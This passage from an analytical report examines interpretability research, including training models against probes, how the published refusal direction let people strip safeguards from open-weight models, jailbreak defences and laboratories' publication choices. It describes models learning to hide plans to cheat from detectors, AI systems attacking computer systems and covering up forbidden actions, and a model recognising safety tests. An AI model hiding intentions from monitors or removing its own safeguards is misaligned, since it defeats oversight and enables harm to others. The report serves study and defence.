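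They also tested the methods on a mixture of harmless conversations and bad financial advice, where they knew which examples caused the problem. Without filtering, 18.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Filtering half the data with a probe reduced this to 2.7 per cent, but filtering with a language model that read the examples reduced it to zero. In Goodfire's test, however, the probe did better than the language model. The clearest advantage of using probes to choose data is therefore that they cost less. It is less clear that they find problems a good reader would miss.

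### Does training against a detector teach a model to evade it?

If a developer rewards a model for a good score from a detector, the model may learn to get the score without changing its behaviour. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discusses an example from OpenAI. When researchers penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning the plan. Some people in AI safety call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique".

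The main worry about training with interpretability tools is that it could undermine audits. Some developers hope to use interpretability as a final test for hidden aims, with tools that played no part in training. If training has taught a model to hide certain information from detectors, a clean audit is weak evidence that the model has no hidden aims.

Goodfire agrees that the simplest approach fails. In that approach, the probe reads the model being trained and the gradient passes through the probe, so each update directly changes the activations to improve the score. Suppose a probe for false claims reads only the first of two coordinates, so it gives the activation (3, 1) a score of 3. The model can learn to represent the same claim as (0, 4), which scores 0 even though the claim is still false.

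*Features as Rewards* avoids this in two ways. Training uses only the final score, with no gradient from the probe, and the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model. The copy's activations depend only on its input text, so the model in training can change its score only by writing something different. That model could still have learned to write false corrections that the probe scores highly. It didn't, and McGrath's explanation is that writing better corrections was easier to learn.

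The results support this for hallucinations. Gemini's web searches confirmed that false claims had become less common. The reward probes also selected passages about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, which suggests that training had not made the probes useless. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that preference training with a probe kept toxicity detectable in the model's activations, but training directly on selected examples had no such advantage. Balsam acknowledges that the research group FAR.AI has found setups in which models learn to evade probes.

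Evasion is therefore a real risk, but it isn't inevitable. These experiments cover the easier cases, because people can check facts and recognise toxic language without looking inside a model. Checking whether a model is hiding its intentions is much harder. Balsam and McGrath advise against using their methods on frontier models for now, and Balsam would not currently use them to make a model less deceptive.

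Goodfire also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders would need little enough compute to use throughout training, while slower tools such as activation oracles could audit the finished model. This would help only if one kind of tool still worked on a model that had learned to evade the other. Goodfire concedes that both kinds may rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information. Nobody has tested the proposal on a frontier model.

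Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends research on these methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training uses imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are worse than others. He is more worried about probes that developers keep retraining, because the model may learn to hide the information from each new version. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final test.

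One reply to Nanda's post says that it is essential to keep some detector out of training, and that laboratories tend to adopt useful methods unless someone has already shown that those methods cause evasion. Another points out that the reward models laboratories have long used closely resemble probes on a model's last layer. Goodfire's frozen probes therefore depart less from normal practice than the word "forbidden" suggests. Nanda's case for doing the research is convincing, but it doesn't justify using the methods on a frontier model before someone has shown that independent audits still work.

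### What a rival could use

Nearly all of this work uses open-weight models and public data, so it reveals almost nothing about any developer's closed model. The methods are general, so a laboratory can apply them to any model whose weights it holds, including its own closed models. To copy *Features as Rewards*, it would need labelled examples, which it could get by paying for a service like Gemini.

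A trained reward probe, unlike a monitoring probe, could also be useful for models other than its own. A frozen model can read text from any source, so a developer could use Gemma and its probes to score a different model's answers. Prasad and colleagues note that the model being scored can differ from the one with the probes, but they did not test this.

*Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) tested a similar kind of transfer with training data. It used one of Google's public sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3 12B to choose 100 examples for fine-tuning other companies' models. After training on these examples, Qwen 3 8B's answers beat a reference model's 13.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent after training on the full dataset and 12.0 per cent after training on 100 random examples. The released tool therefore helped a different model slightly, but a rival could have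 done better without it, because another selection method that didn't use a sparse autoencoder reached 15.6 per cent.

The benefit to a rival has been modest so far. Training with probes reduced Gemma's hallucinations by 10 per cent when the model ran alone, and filtering data worked for some behaviours but not others. Rewards that take little compute could matter much more if they worked for other tasks that are hard to grade. Prasad and colleagues suggest using them to shorten a model's code or reasoning without reducing accuracy. That would be a clear capability externality, and a rival could copy it from the paper.

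Goodfire doesn't publish everything it finds. In the interview, McGrath gives commercial reasons and says the company also wants to be able to withhold a method that turns out to be dangerous. A rival can therefore read about Goodfire's aims and some of its methods, but not the algorithms for selecting changes from a gradient.

A developer could reveal more about its model by publishing what these methods find in its private data. Goodfire was able to trace OLMo 2's fault to individual training examples, and to four of the 20 models that had written the responses, because Ai2 had released the data and the intermediate versions of the model. Ai2 (2026) presents Goodfire's work as a use of Ai2's open post-training tools and data. If a closed developer published the same analysis of its own model, rivals could learn which subjects its training data covered, where the responses came from and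 which labels were wrong.

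## Can a published finding help someone remove a model's safeguards?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that 13 open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depended largely on one direction in their activations to refuse harmful requests. Others soon used the finding to make versions of open-weight models that don't refuse. The paper disclosed no trade secrets, so any harm from it falls on the victims of misuse rather than on a developer's business.

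### Who could use the finding

Only someone who holds a model's weights can act on the finding directly, because commercial services don't let users read or change activations. The provider of a closed model can also screen requests and suspend accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through a fine-tuning service, without needing to know how refusal works.

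Open-weight models start with fewer safeguards. A developer can supply filters with the weights, but users can switch them off, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the model, mainly its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

One person who knows how to remove a model's refusals can share the modified model with many others who don't. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidance that the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They add that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power to run, so the risk from those models comes mostly from well-resourced groups.

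### When publication favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge whether publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway. Defenders gain little if no good fix exists or if the fix is slow to reach the people who need it.

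By this standard, publishing a flaw in ordinary software often improves security. Attackers can often find such flaws themselves, programmers can often fix them within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

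They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. The refusal finding is different because the weakness is in the model, so a developer can train a better one, though getting people to use it is difficult.

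### What attackers could already do

Fine-tuning could already weaken refusals before 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists one study that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

The finding offered a way to remove a model's safeguards without further training and with little damage to its other abilities. An experienced attacker saved perhaps $200 and some effort. People who could follow instructions but had never fine-tuned a model gained more, especially once others had automated the method, as Brugere, Jiang and colleagues report in *INSEP* (2026). Shevlane and Dafoe call this group, who can apply a result but not discover it, the "Goldilocks zone". Automation extends that zone to people with very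 little skill.

Another research group would probably have published the finding before long, since researchers had already found directions for sentiment, humour and many other concepts, and refusal was an obvious one to look for. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as an excuse for publishing, because every group could use it. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A better defence of the 2024 paper is that attackers could already get much the same result by fine-tuning. The paper made an existing kind of misuse cheaper and easier, which is a smaller harm than making a new kind possible.

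### What defenders learned about refusal

The finding also helped explain jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering a harmful request. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested six kinds of jailbreak and found that all six reduced activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83 per cent. Jailbreaks work on closed models too, so this explanation is useful to developers who never release their weights.

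A provider can also use the direction to make a model refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defence that pushes the model towards refusal when a detector recognises a harmful request. One type of jailbreak succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time without the defence and 3.3 per cent with it. But the defence operates while the model runs, so anyone running their own copy could leave it out.

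*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises later evidence that several directions can control refusal, and that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful, and a monitor that reads its activations might detect this even when the model answers.

Coalson and Hong found that removing one direction was still enough to disable refusal in the four models they checked, so having several directions doesn't necessarily make a model safer. But *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the best single direction in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reversed only 4 per cent of refusals without making the model incoherent. So the 2024 finding holds for many models but not all.

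Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests why refusal becomes so concentrated. Many of the refusals in a typical training set start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each example changes the model's activations to make its own first word more likely, so examples that share a first word push in similar directions. Labunets measures the variety of first words with a quantity called stable rank, which here is

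$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the share of refusals that start with the most common first word. If 90 of 100 refusals start with the same word, the stable rank is about 1.1. If ten words start ten refusals each, it is 10. In experiments on a model with 1 billion parameters, more varied openings went with refusals that were harder to remove. Varying the openings would cost a developer very little, but nobody knows yet whether it works as well in large models.

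### Training that makes refusal harder to remove

Coalson and Hong train a model to have several independent ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that the model relies on, block it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. They tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
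|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 28.4% | 95.4% |
| Four other defences | 2.1 to 11.1% | 70.5 to 77.8% |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 1.6% | 88.5% |

The method's advantage over the best competing defence, 1.6 against 2.1 per cent, was not statistically significant. The clearer improvement is that the model still answers most harmless requests. However, one type of jailbreak still succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time on one of the models.

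These jailbreaks were all prompts, but the researchers also tested blocking directions inside the trained model. In Llama 3 8B, blocking all ten directions raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0 to only 1 per cent. A version trained by blocking one direction per round answered 97 per cent.

Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase try to make the refusal direction harder for attackers to find. Their method, INSEP, trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look more alike along that direction, but the model still refuses the harmful ones. They compared it with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using attacks that mostly edited the weights. On one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, INSEP cut the average harm score from 0.50 to 0.08, where 1 is the worst.

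A low harm score can be misleading, because a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense is also harmless. One defence achieved a harm score near zero on a small Llama model by making it refuse 86 per cent of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined safety, response quality and retained knowledge into a single score from 0 to 1. The INSEP defence averaged 0.80 across the eight models, the next best defence 0.56, and the undefended models 0.47. Each of the six other defences scored worse than no defence on at least two of the models.

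Publishing that comparison created a smaller version of the same dilemma, because it could help an attacker choose a target. Brugere and colleagues decided withholding it would be worse, since developers would keep relying on defences that don't work.

They did not test INSEP against fine-tuning, or against an attacker who searches the defended model for a new direction. Even if it completely blocked attacks based on the 2024 finding, an attacker could go back to the older method, fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that even the best defences added after a model's main training last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when independent testers try to undo them. That is a small amount of fine-tuning, since each step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples.

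### Removing the knowledge instead

A model that doesn't know how to do something dangerous can't explain it, even if it is willing to. Developers can try to keep such knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training data for terms linked to dangerous biology and removed documents that contained several of them. The strictest version removed about 8 per cent of the main collection. In another version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

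The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but about as well as before on unrelated tests. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with other defences withstood.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. An additional defence helped with this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing rare facts. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

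It is also unclear how much 10,000 steps would hinder an attacker. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data may be harder to get than computing power. The relatively harmless biology texts and test questions they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting data could hinder an attacker without expert help more than the number of steps.

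Filtering is the most promising of these defences because it limits what an attacker gains by removing refusals. But the 2024 finding contributed little to it. O'Brien and colleagues were responding mainly to fine-tuning attacks and would have had the same reason to try filtering if nobody had published anything about a refusal direction. The finding contributed more directly to methods such as Coalson and Hong's training and INSEP.

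### Why released weights can't be patched

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model. Casper and colleagues say people download it more than 3 million times a month.

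Old copies of ordinary software also stay in circulation, but most users want the patch because the flaw puts them at risk, whereas a flaw in a model's refusals mainly puts other people at risk. Someone who wants a model to answer harmful requests has good reason to keep the old version, and can run it offline indefinitely. Tse and colleagues point out that users with no bad intentions may not update either. Many will have built products on the old weights or fine-tuned their own versions, and would have to repeat that work if they updated.

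Carlini and colleagues' warning about output scores led to a better outcome because providers could stop the attack for everyone by changing their APIs. A warning about refusal could have given developers time to improve their next open-weight models, but it couldn't have protected those already released.

Defenders therefore benefit only when developers release new models with better safeguards, which takes time and is voluntary. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. But old models become less dangerous by comparison as better ones appear, so strengthening the safeguards on each new release would gradually reduce the harm.

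Publishing the 2024 finding still seems defensible, mainly because fine-tuning was already cheap and effective. The same argument would not apply to every finding about safeguards. If researchers found a cheap way to restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out, publishing it would give attackers something that is currently hard to get, and no update could protect models already released.

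### What changes when the reader is a rival

A rival laboratory doesn't need this kind of finding to misuse its own models, because it holds the weights and decides whether to train the models to refuse at all. It can also fine-tune any open-weight model from another company at little cost. Even if an American developer told it exactly how refusal works in a closed model, the rival would have to steal the weights before it could use that knowledge to change the model.

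The risk comes from the wider public, including people who download open-weight models and lack a laboratory's expertise. A private exchange between two laboratories would reach far fewer of these people than a public paper would, although either laboratory could later publish or leak what it learned.

A rival that releases open-weight models is also one of the few organisations that can apply a fix. If an American laboratory found a better way to make refusals hard to remove and told only American developers, people could still download Chinese models that lacked it. Z.ai's guidance with Concordia AI suggests that at least one such developer is interested in the problem.

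## Why do laboratories publish interpretability research, and who thinks they should hold it back?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI compete for customers and staff, yet all three publish research on how models work, including methods the other two can use. They most often give safety as the reason. Some researchers who share that concern would rather the laboratories published less, because they expect the findings to also speed up AI progress.

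### Anthropic's case for publishing

The safety argument is older than most of the tools. testingthewaters quotes it from a 2021 paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which Elhage and colleagues pointed out that developers and users keep discovering abilities, some of them harmful, in large models even years after training. Reverse-engineering a model might explain such problems, reveal others, and help researchers anticipate problems in future models.

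That is a reason to do the research, but a company could do all of it in private and make only its own models safer. The case for publishing also assumes that other companies are building powerful models and will use what they read. Anthropic comes close to saying this in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement of its strategy. It says it has focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research with "broad value for the AI community", under the motto "show, don't tell".

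Andy Matuschak finds that statement unpersuasive in *Anthropic*, a page of public notes about it. He asks whether other laboratories will take any notice of published safety work, and why they would. He also objects that Anthropic never discusses incentives, although its founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from moving faster.

There is now fairly good evidence that other companies pay attention to published interpretability research. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Goodfire helped replicate circuit tracing, and Alibaba has trained sparse autoencoders on its own models. But readers can also use the research for purposes other than safety. Academics used Anthropic's paper on induction heads to design faster models.

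In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. He also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. On those estimates, the diagnostic tools could arrive several years after the systems that need them, so Amodei wanted many more people working on interpretability. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, and encouraged academics to join because much of the work needs little computing power. His plan depends on publication, because outsiders can't extend research they can't read.

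Amodei also wanted interpretability to settle arguments. He wrote that nobody had found solid evidence of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power in realistic conditions, and that the debate had become polarised as a result. He thinks convincing evidence, if it ever appears, will most likely come from looking inside a model. Anthropic would have to show that evidence to a government or a sceptical competitor to persuade them.

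Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He gave mortgage lending as an example of a field where the law requires explanations. He told competitors who didn't want Anthropic to gain this advantage to invest in interpretability themselves.

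If a developer publishes how it gained an advantage, rivals can soon gain it too. Anthropic can partly avoid this by publishing its methods but keeping private the tools it has trained for Claude. A bank that wanted to know why Claude had recommended rejecting a loan would still have to ask Anthropic, even if it had read the papers on attribution graphs.

Amodei supports both this openness and restrictions on chip exports to China. He argues that if the United States has a lead of a year or two, it could use part of it to get interpretability working before building the most powerful systems. He says that faster interpretability research, light transparency rules and export controls all have "few meaningful downsides". He doesn't consider whether published findings could help Chinese developers catch up or make models more capable everywhere. Other researchers had raised the second concern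 two years earlier.

### What Anthropic gets back

Anthropic said it released its circuit-tracing library in May 2025 "so that anyone can build on our research". Participants in its fellowship programme led the project, working with an outside group called Decode Research. Two weeks later, Johnny Lin announced in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that people could generate and share attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Lin's team also released a new method for labelling features automatically, which is better at recognising those that make the model produce a particular next word. Anthropic can use that improvement on its own models without having paid to develop it.

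Outsiders can also check a published method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies Anthropic's technique to a case where researchers already know the answer. If the method gives the wrong graph for a familiar mechanism, researchers can't trust it with an unfamiliar one. Outsiders can run this test only on models whose activations they can read, so it doesn't check Anthropic's findings about Claude.

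Anthropic's interpretability team publishes rough work as well as finished papers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improvements to the Jacobian lens appeared in a series of updates that the team asks people to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some updates make minor points that the team doesn't expect to turn into a paper. These posts take little time to write and save other researchers from repeating small experiments. They are also harder to review carefully before publication, because their value depends on coming out quickly.

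### From complete understanding to urgent problems

For years, the Anthropic team mainly aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. By December 2026, Lindsey says, it was concentrating on work that could help with safety soon, partly because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey cites Anthropic's published investigations of such incidents, which often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

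Developers need to explain why a model misbehaved because the right response depends on the cause. Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the software that monitors it. If it did so by mistake, the developer should fix the fault and carry on. If it was trying to escape oversight, the developer may have to stop using the model, and other companies should check theirs. The two cases can look identical from outside, so a developer that wants others to take disruptive action will need to show them good evidence. Publishing an investigation also protects the developer's reputation, since customers who hear about an attack and get no explanation may assume the worst.

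This change of aim may lead Anthropic's publications to reveal more about its own models and less about neural networks in general. A complete theory of how neural networks work would help any developer build them, whereas an investigation of a single incident mostly concerns one model and the training that produced it. The team is, however, continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

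Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. In December 2025, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They would work directly on problems that affect whether advanced AI goes well, choose the ones that suited their strengths, and judge progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described grounding the research in proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that researchers can try on today's models as stand-ins for safety problems.

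Two of the eight, Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, also worked on Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for models that Google had already made public. For Gemini, which is closed, Google has published probe designs and training methods instead. OpenAI similarly released trained sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small but not for GPT-4.

All three companies already hold back trained tools for their closed models but publish methods and general findings. The 2023 debate about secrecy was mainly about those methods and findings.

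### The argument for holding back

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, collected opinions on the question in 2023 and added their own. They started from the idea that a system is easier to improve when people understand it. As interpretability tools get better, their usefulness for making models safe and for making them capable should therefore grow in roughly the same proportion. By 2023, detailed studies of particular networks had led to very few gains in capability. Hobbhahn and Chan didn't find this reassuring, because it might only mean that the tools were still too weak to help with anything.

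"Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?", a 2023 post, argues against a general rule on publication. It recommends that researchers weigh how much a finding would help safety against how much it would advance capabilities. They should first show work that seems risky to a small number of trusted people and organisations, it says, and publish the rest widely.

Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a few publishing decisions probably account for most of the good or harm. That makes it difficult to learn from experience. Suppose one interpretability paper in 50 does serious damage. A researcher who publishes five papers has about a 90 per cent chance of doing no damage at all, since

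$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

so a good record over a few papers says almost nothing about the next one.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, wrote that if he could magically coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community that shared freely among its members but not with outsiders. Its members would promise not to use their findings to make AI more capable until people understood intelligence well enough to use that knowledge wisely.

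Soares gave his reasons in a separate post the same year, and they were more cautious than this summary suggests. He thought the field was not yet close to any insight that would greatly improve capabilities. He accepted that it needed to grow and that secrecy would slow its growth. He also said that anyone worried about leaks should start with the ordinary capabilities research that companies were publishing openly. But if interpretability ever became good enough to prevent a disaster, he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements along the way, and he thought they would have to start working in private before they found them.

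It would be hard to choose the right moment to start withholding findings. A field can't withdraw a finding after publishing it, and the people best placed to notice that a finding is dangerous would be those who had just made it, often under pressure to publish. Another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's collection therefore wanted to start setting up procedures for secrecy at once, including vetting, nondisclosure agreements, and clearer expectations about what stays private. Otherwise researchers might have to create them later, when delay would do the most harm.

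The same contributor made the boldest claim about capabilities, arguing that to detect deception reliably, researchers might need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in ordinary code that performed about as well as GPT-2. Anyone with that understanding could expect to improve models enormously, the contributor argued, because engineers had found existing designs largely by educated guesswork, and those designs were probably far from the best that the available chips and data allowed.

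### The argument for openness

Nanda disagreed with the emphasis on secrecy. He thought the choice of research projects mattered more than rules about publication, because if publishing a project would do harm, researchers should usually work on something better instead. He wanted a large field that included academics, some of whom would be excited about making models more capable, and he considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for such a field.

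Nanda thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve a model without helping anyone understand it. He argued against trying to predict indirect effects, such as attracting people to the field or somebody later building on a basic insight, because doing so leads to paralysis. He thought beginners in particular worry about these effects far too much.

Stephen Casper, who later wrote about safeguards for open-weight models, agreed that researchers should often avoid work that seems too risky to publish. He added that people who do such work should have no financial stake in the results, which would exclude anyone at an AI company who owns its shares. He also noted that many methods of making a network easier to interpret made it perform worse, so publishing those methods would do little to advance capabilities.

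Some participants argued that a useful finding should make a bigger relative difference to interpretability research than to capabilities research, because interpretability has far fewer researchers. Suppose 2,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on interpretability, and a paper gives each field the equivalent of one extra researcher. Interpretability would speed up by 1 per cent and capabilities by 0.05 per cent.

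This argument is flawed because everyone can use a finding at once, unlike an extra member of staff. If the paper saves every researcher in both fields a week of work a year, both fields speed up by about 2 per cent, so interpretability gains no relative advantage. The paper's relevance to each field therefore matters more than the size of the fields.

A better argument for openness is that software tools improve because many people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, and a tool kept inside one group doesn't get those benefits. One participant would accept AI progress arriving six months earlier over a five-year period if everyone could easily look inside their own models. Lin's labelling method is a small example of the improvement this participant had in mind.

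Others replied that publicity also attracts capabilities researchers, who will give most credit to the interpretability work that helps them. A field that seeks their approval may drift towards that kind of work. One critic of publication preferred invitation-only workshops. But when asked how private sharing between organisations would work, this critic admitted that they mostly meant each research group should keep its work to itself, because they had no better idea.

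In a separate exchange, one researcher claimed that transparency research, an older name for much the same work, had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", and challenged others to name a major advance that had depended on it. The proposed test was to measure a model's general performance and its safety separately, then see which one an intervention improved. In response, someone named Hyena, a faster alternative to attention whose designers had cited the research on induction heads.

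The proposed test works when researchers change a model and can score it before and after, so it can't assess a case like Hyena. The paper on induction heads didn't improve any model and would have passed easily. Its effect came from what other people designed after reading it.

### How the 2023 positions have fared

The researcher's claim that interpretability research does almost nothing to advance capabilities was too strong even when it was made. H3, whose designers also drew on the induction-head research, had already appeared, and Mamba followed later in 2023. The weaker claim that such cases are rare has held up well, since trial and error produced most of the later savings in building and running models.

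Hobbhahn and Chan expected the two kinds of usefulness to rise together, and they look partly right. Some later work clearly has both. Goodfire's use of probes as rewards made Gemma's answers more accurate, which improves both capability and honesty. Its method for tracing bad behaviour to training examples is also a general way to debug a dataset, and Ai2 advertises it for fixing unwanted behaviour without losing wider gains in capability. Other work has been much more useful for one purpose than the other. Knowing that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognises safety tests helps an auditor a great deal but would hardly help an engineer build a stronger model. Gated attention improved prediction but has no obvious use in an audit.

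Hobbhahn and Chan also suggested that a method for separating overlapping concepts would be less likely to advance capabilities if it relied on sparse coding than if it came from a fundamental insight into language models. The sparse autoencoder, a form of sparse coding, became the standard tool and has done little to make models cheaper or better, so their prediction has held up so far.

Casper's trade-off between interpretability and performance may not always hold. In one case, Cammarata retrained an old image model with ordinary architectural improvements, and its last layer also became much easier to interpret.

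Nobody has been able to test the boldest prediction, that understanding models well enough to make them safe would also make them enormously more capable. Researchers can't yet rewrite GPT-2 by hand, let alone a frontier model, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer make complete reverse-engineering their main aim. Meanwhile, models have become far more capable without that understanding. The danger Soares described therefore remains possible but looks more distant than it did in 2023, at least by the route he had in mind. AI systems that do interpretability research themselves could bring it closer, and would make it harder for people to notice when to stop publishing.

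In 2023, Nanda hoped for a field that valued understanding over making a number go up. The two companies' change of direction departs from that hope, because a team that judges its work by performance on proxy tasks is trying to raise a number, even though the number is meant to measure safety. Such tasks are probably a good way to find out whether a tool works. But a tool that works is also more likely to interest people who want better models, so the old finding that interpretability rarely helps capabilities may become less reliable.

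### Sharing with a trusted few

OpenAI now has arrangements that partly resemble Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal to show risky work to a trusted few. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced that the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. It provides a secure environment on its premises, and the rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication.

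*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms in more detail. Depending on the assessment, the outsiders may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is much more than any laboratory puts in a paper. In return, they accept limits on what they publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if this includes the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

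Under these terms, the public might learn that a model tried to evade its monitors but not which part of the training encouraged it. Without the evidence, readers have to trust the assessor, which is easier if the assessor doesn't depend on the developer for money or access. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give such evaluators the same access as employees.

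The arrangement also differs from Soares's closed community, whose members would share findings with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Here, one developer gives information to a few assessors and is free to use what they find.

### Goodfire and the price of interpretability

Goodfire is a research group, a supplier and a critic of complete openness. It withholds some methods for both commercial and safety reasons, according to Tom McGrath. This is the clearest example of the selective publication that Hobbhahn and Chan recommended, although the company deciding what to publish also has a product to sell. Outsiders can't tell whether an algorithm that Goodfire hasn't published is dangerous or only commercially valuable.

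In 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI that summer. Mowshowitz repeats the report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable another way.

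The talks are good evidence that interpretability has commercial value, but weaker evidence about the value of published findings, since OpenAI could already read Goodfire's papers for free. OpenAI would have been paying for what the papers leave out, including the staff, the software, the unpublished algorithms and the ability to apply them quickly to its own models. If anything, a price above $5 billion suggests that a rival still lacks a great deal after reading everything a leading interpretability group has published.

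Publishing may still have helped to attract the buyer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire. Cammarata argued in a public essay that neurons are mostly readable. A company can gain more from being known for an idea than it loses by sharing it with competitors, especially if those competitors then want to hire the people who had the idea or buy their company.

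Under the agreement that OpenAI and Goodfire eventually announced, Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's software to monitor training runs, find faults and study alignment. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI says its researchers will use the findings to improve safety. But the method isn't limited to safety faults, and finding faults in a training run can also save computing power or produce a better model.

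### Stated reasons and other incentives

Safety is the reason that laboratories give most often, and their conduct supports it to some extent. If Anthropic had cared only about its own position, it could have kept its circuit-tracing tools. But other motives would lead a company to publish many of the same things, and the evidence for them varies:

| Motive | Evidence | How strong the evidence is |
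|---|---|---|
| Make other developers' models safer | Anthropic's stated aims; free methods and tools that competitors use | Strong, though other motives predict the same releases |
| Get checks and improvements from outsiders | Goodfire's replication; Lin's labelling method | Strong for the benefit, weaker for the motive |
| Win customers | Amodei's plan for a "unique advantage" | Strong for doing the research, weak for publishing it |
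| Recruit researchers | Job openings in Amodei's essay; a fellowship programme whose members led a release | Moderate |
| Build a reputation | The motto "show, don't tell"; public explanations of incidents | Indirect |
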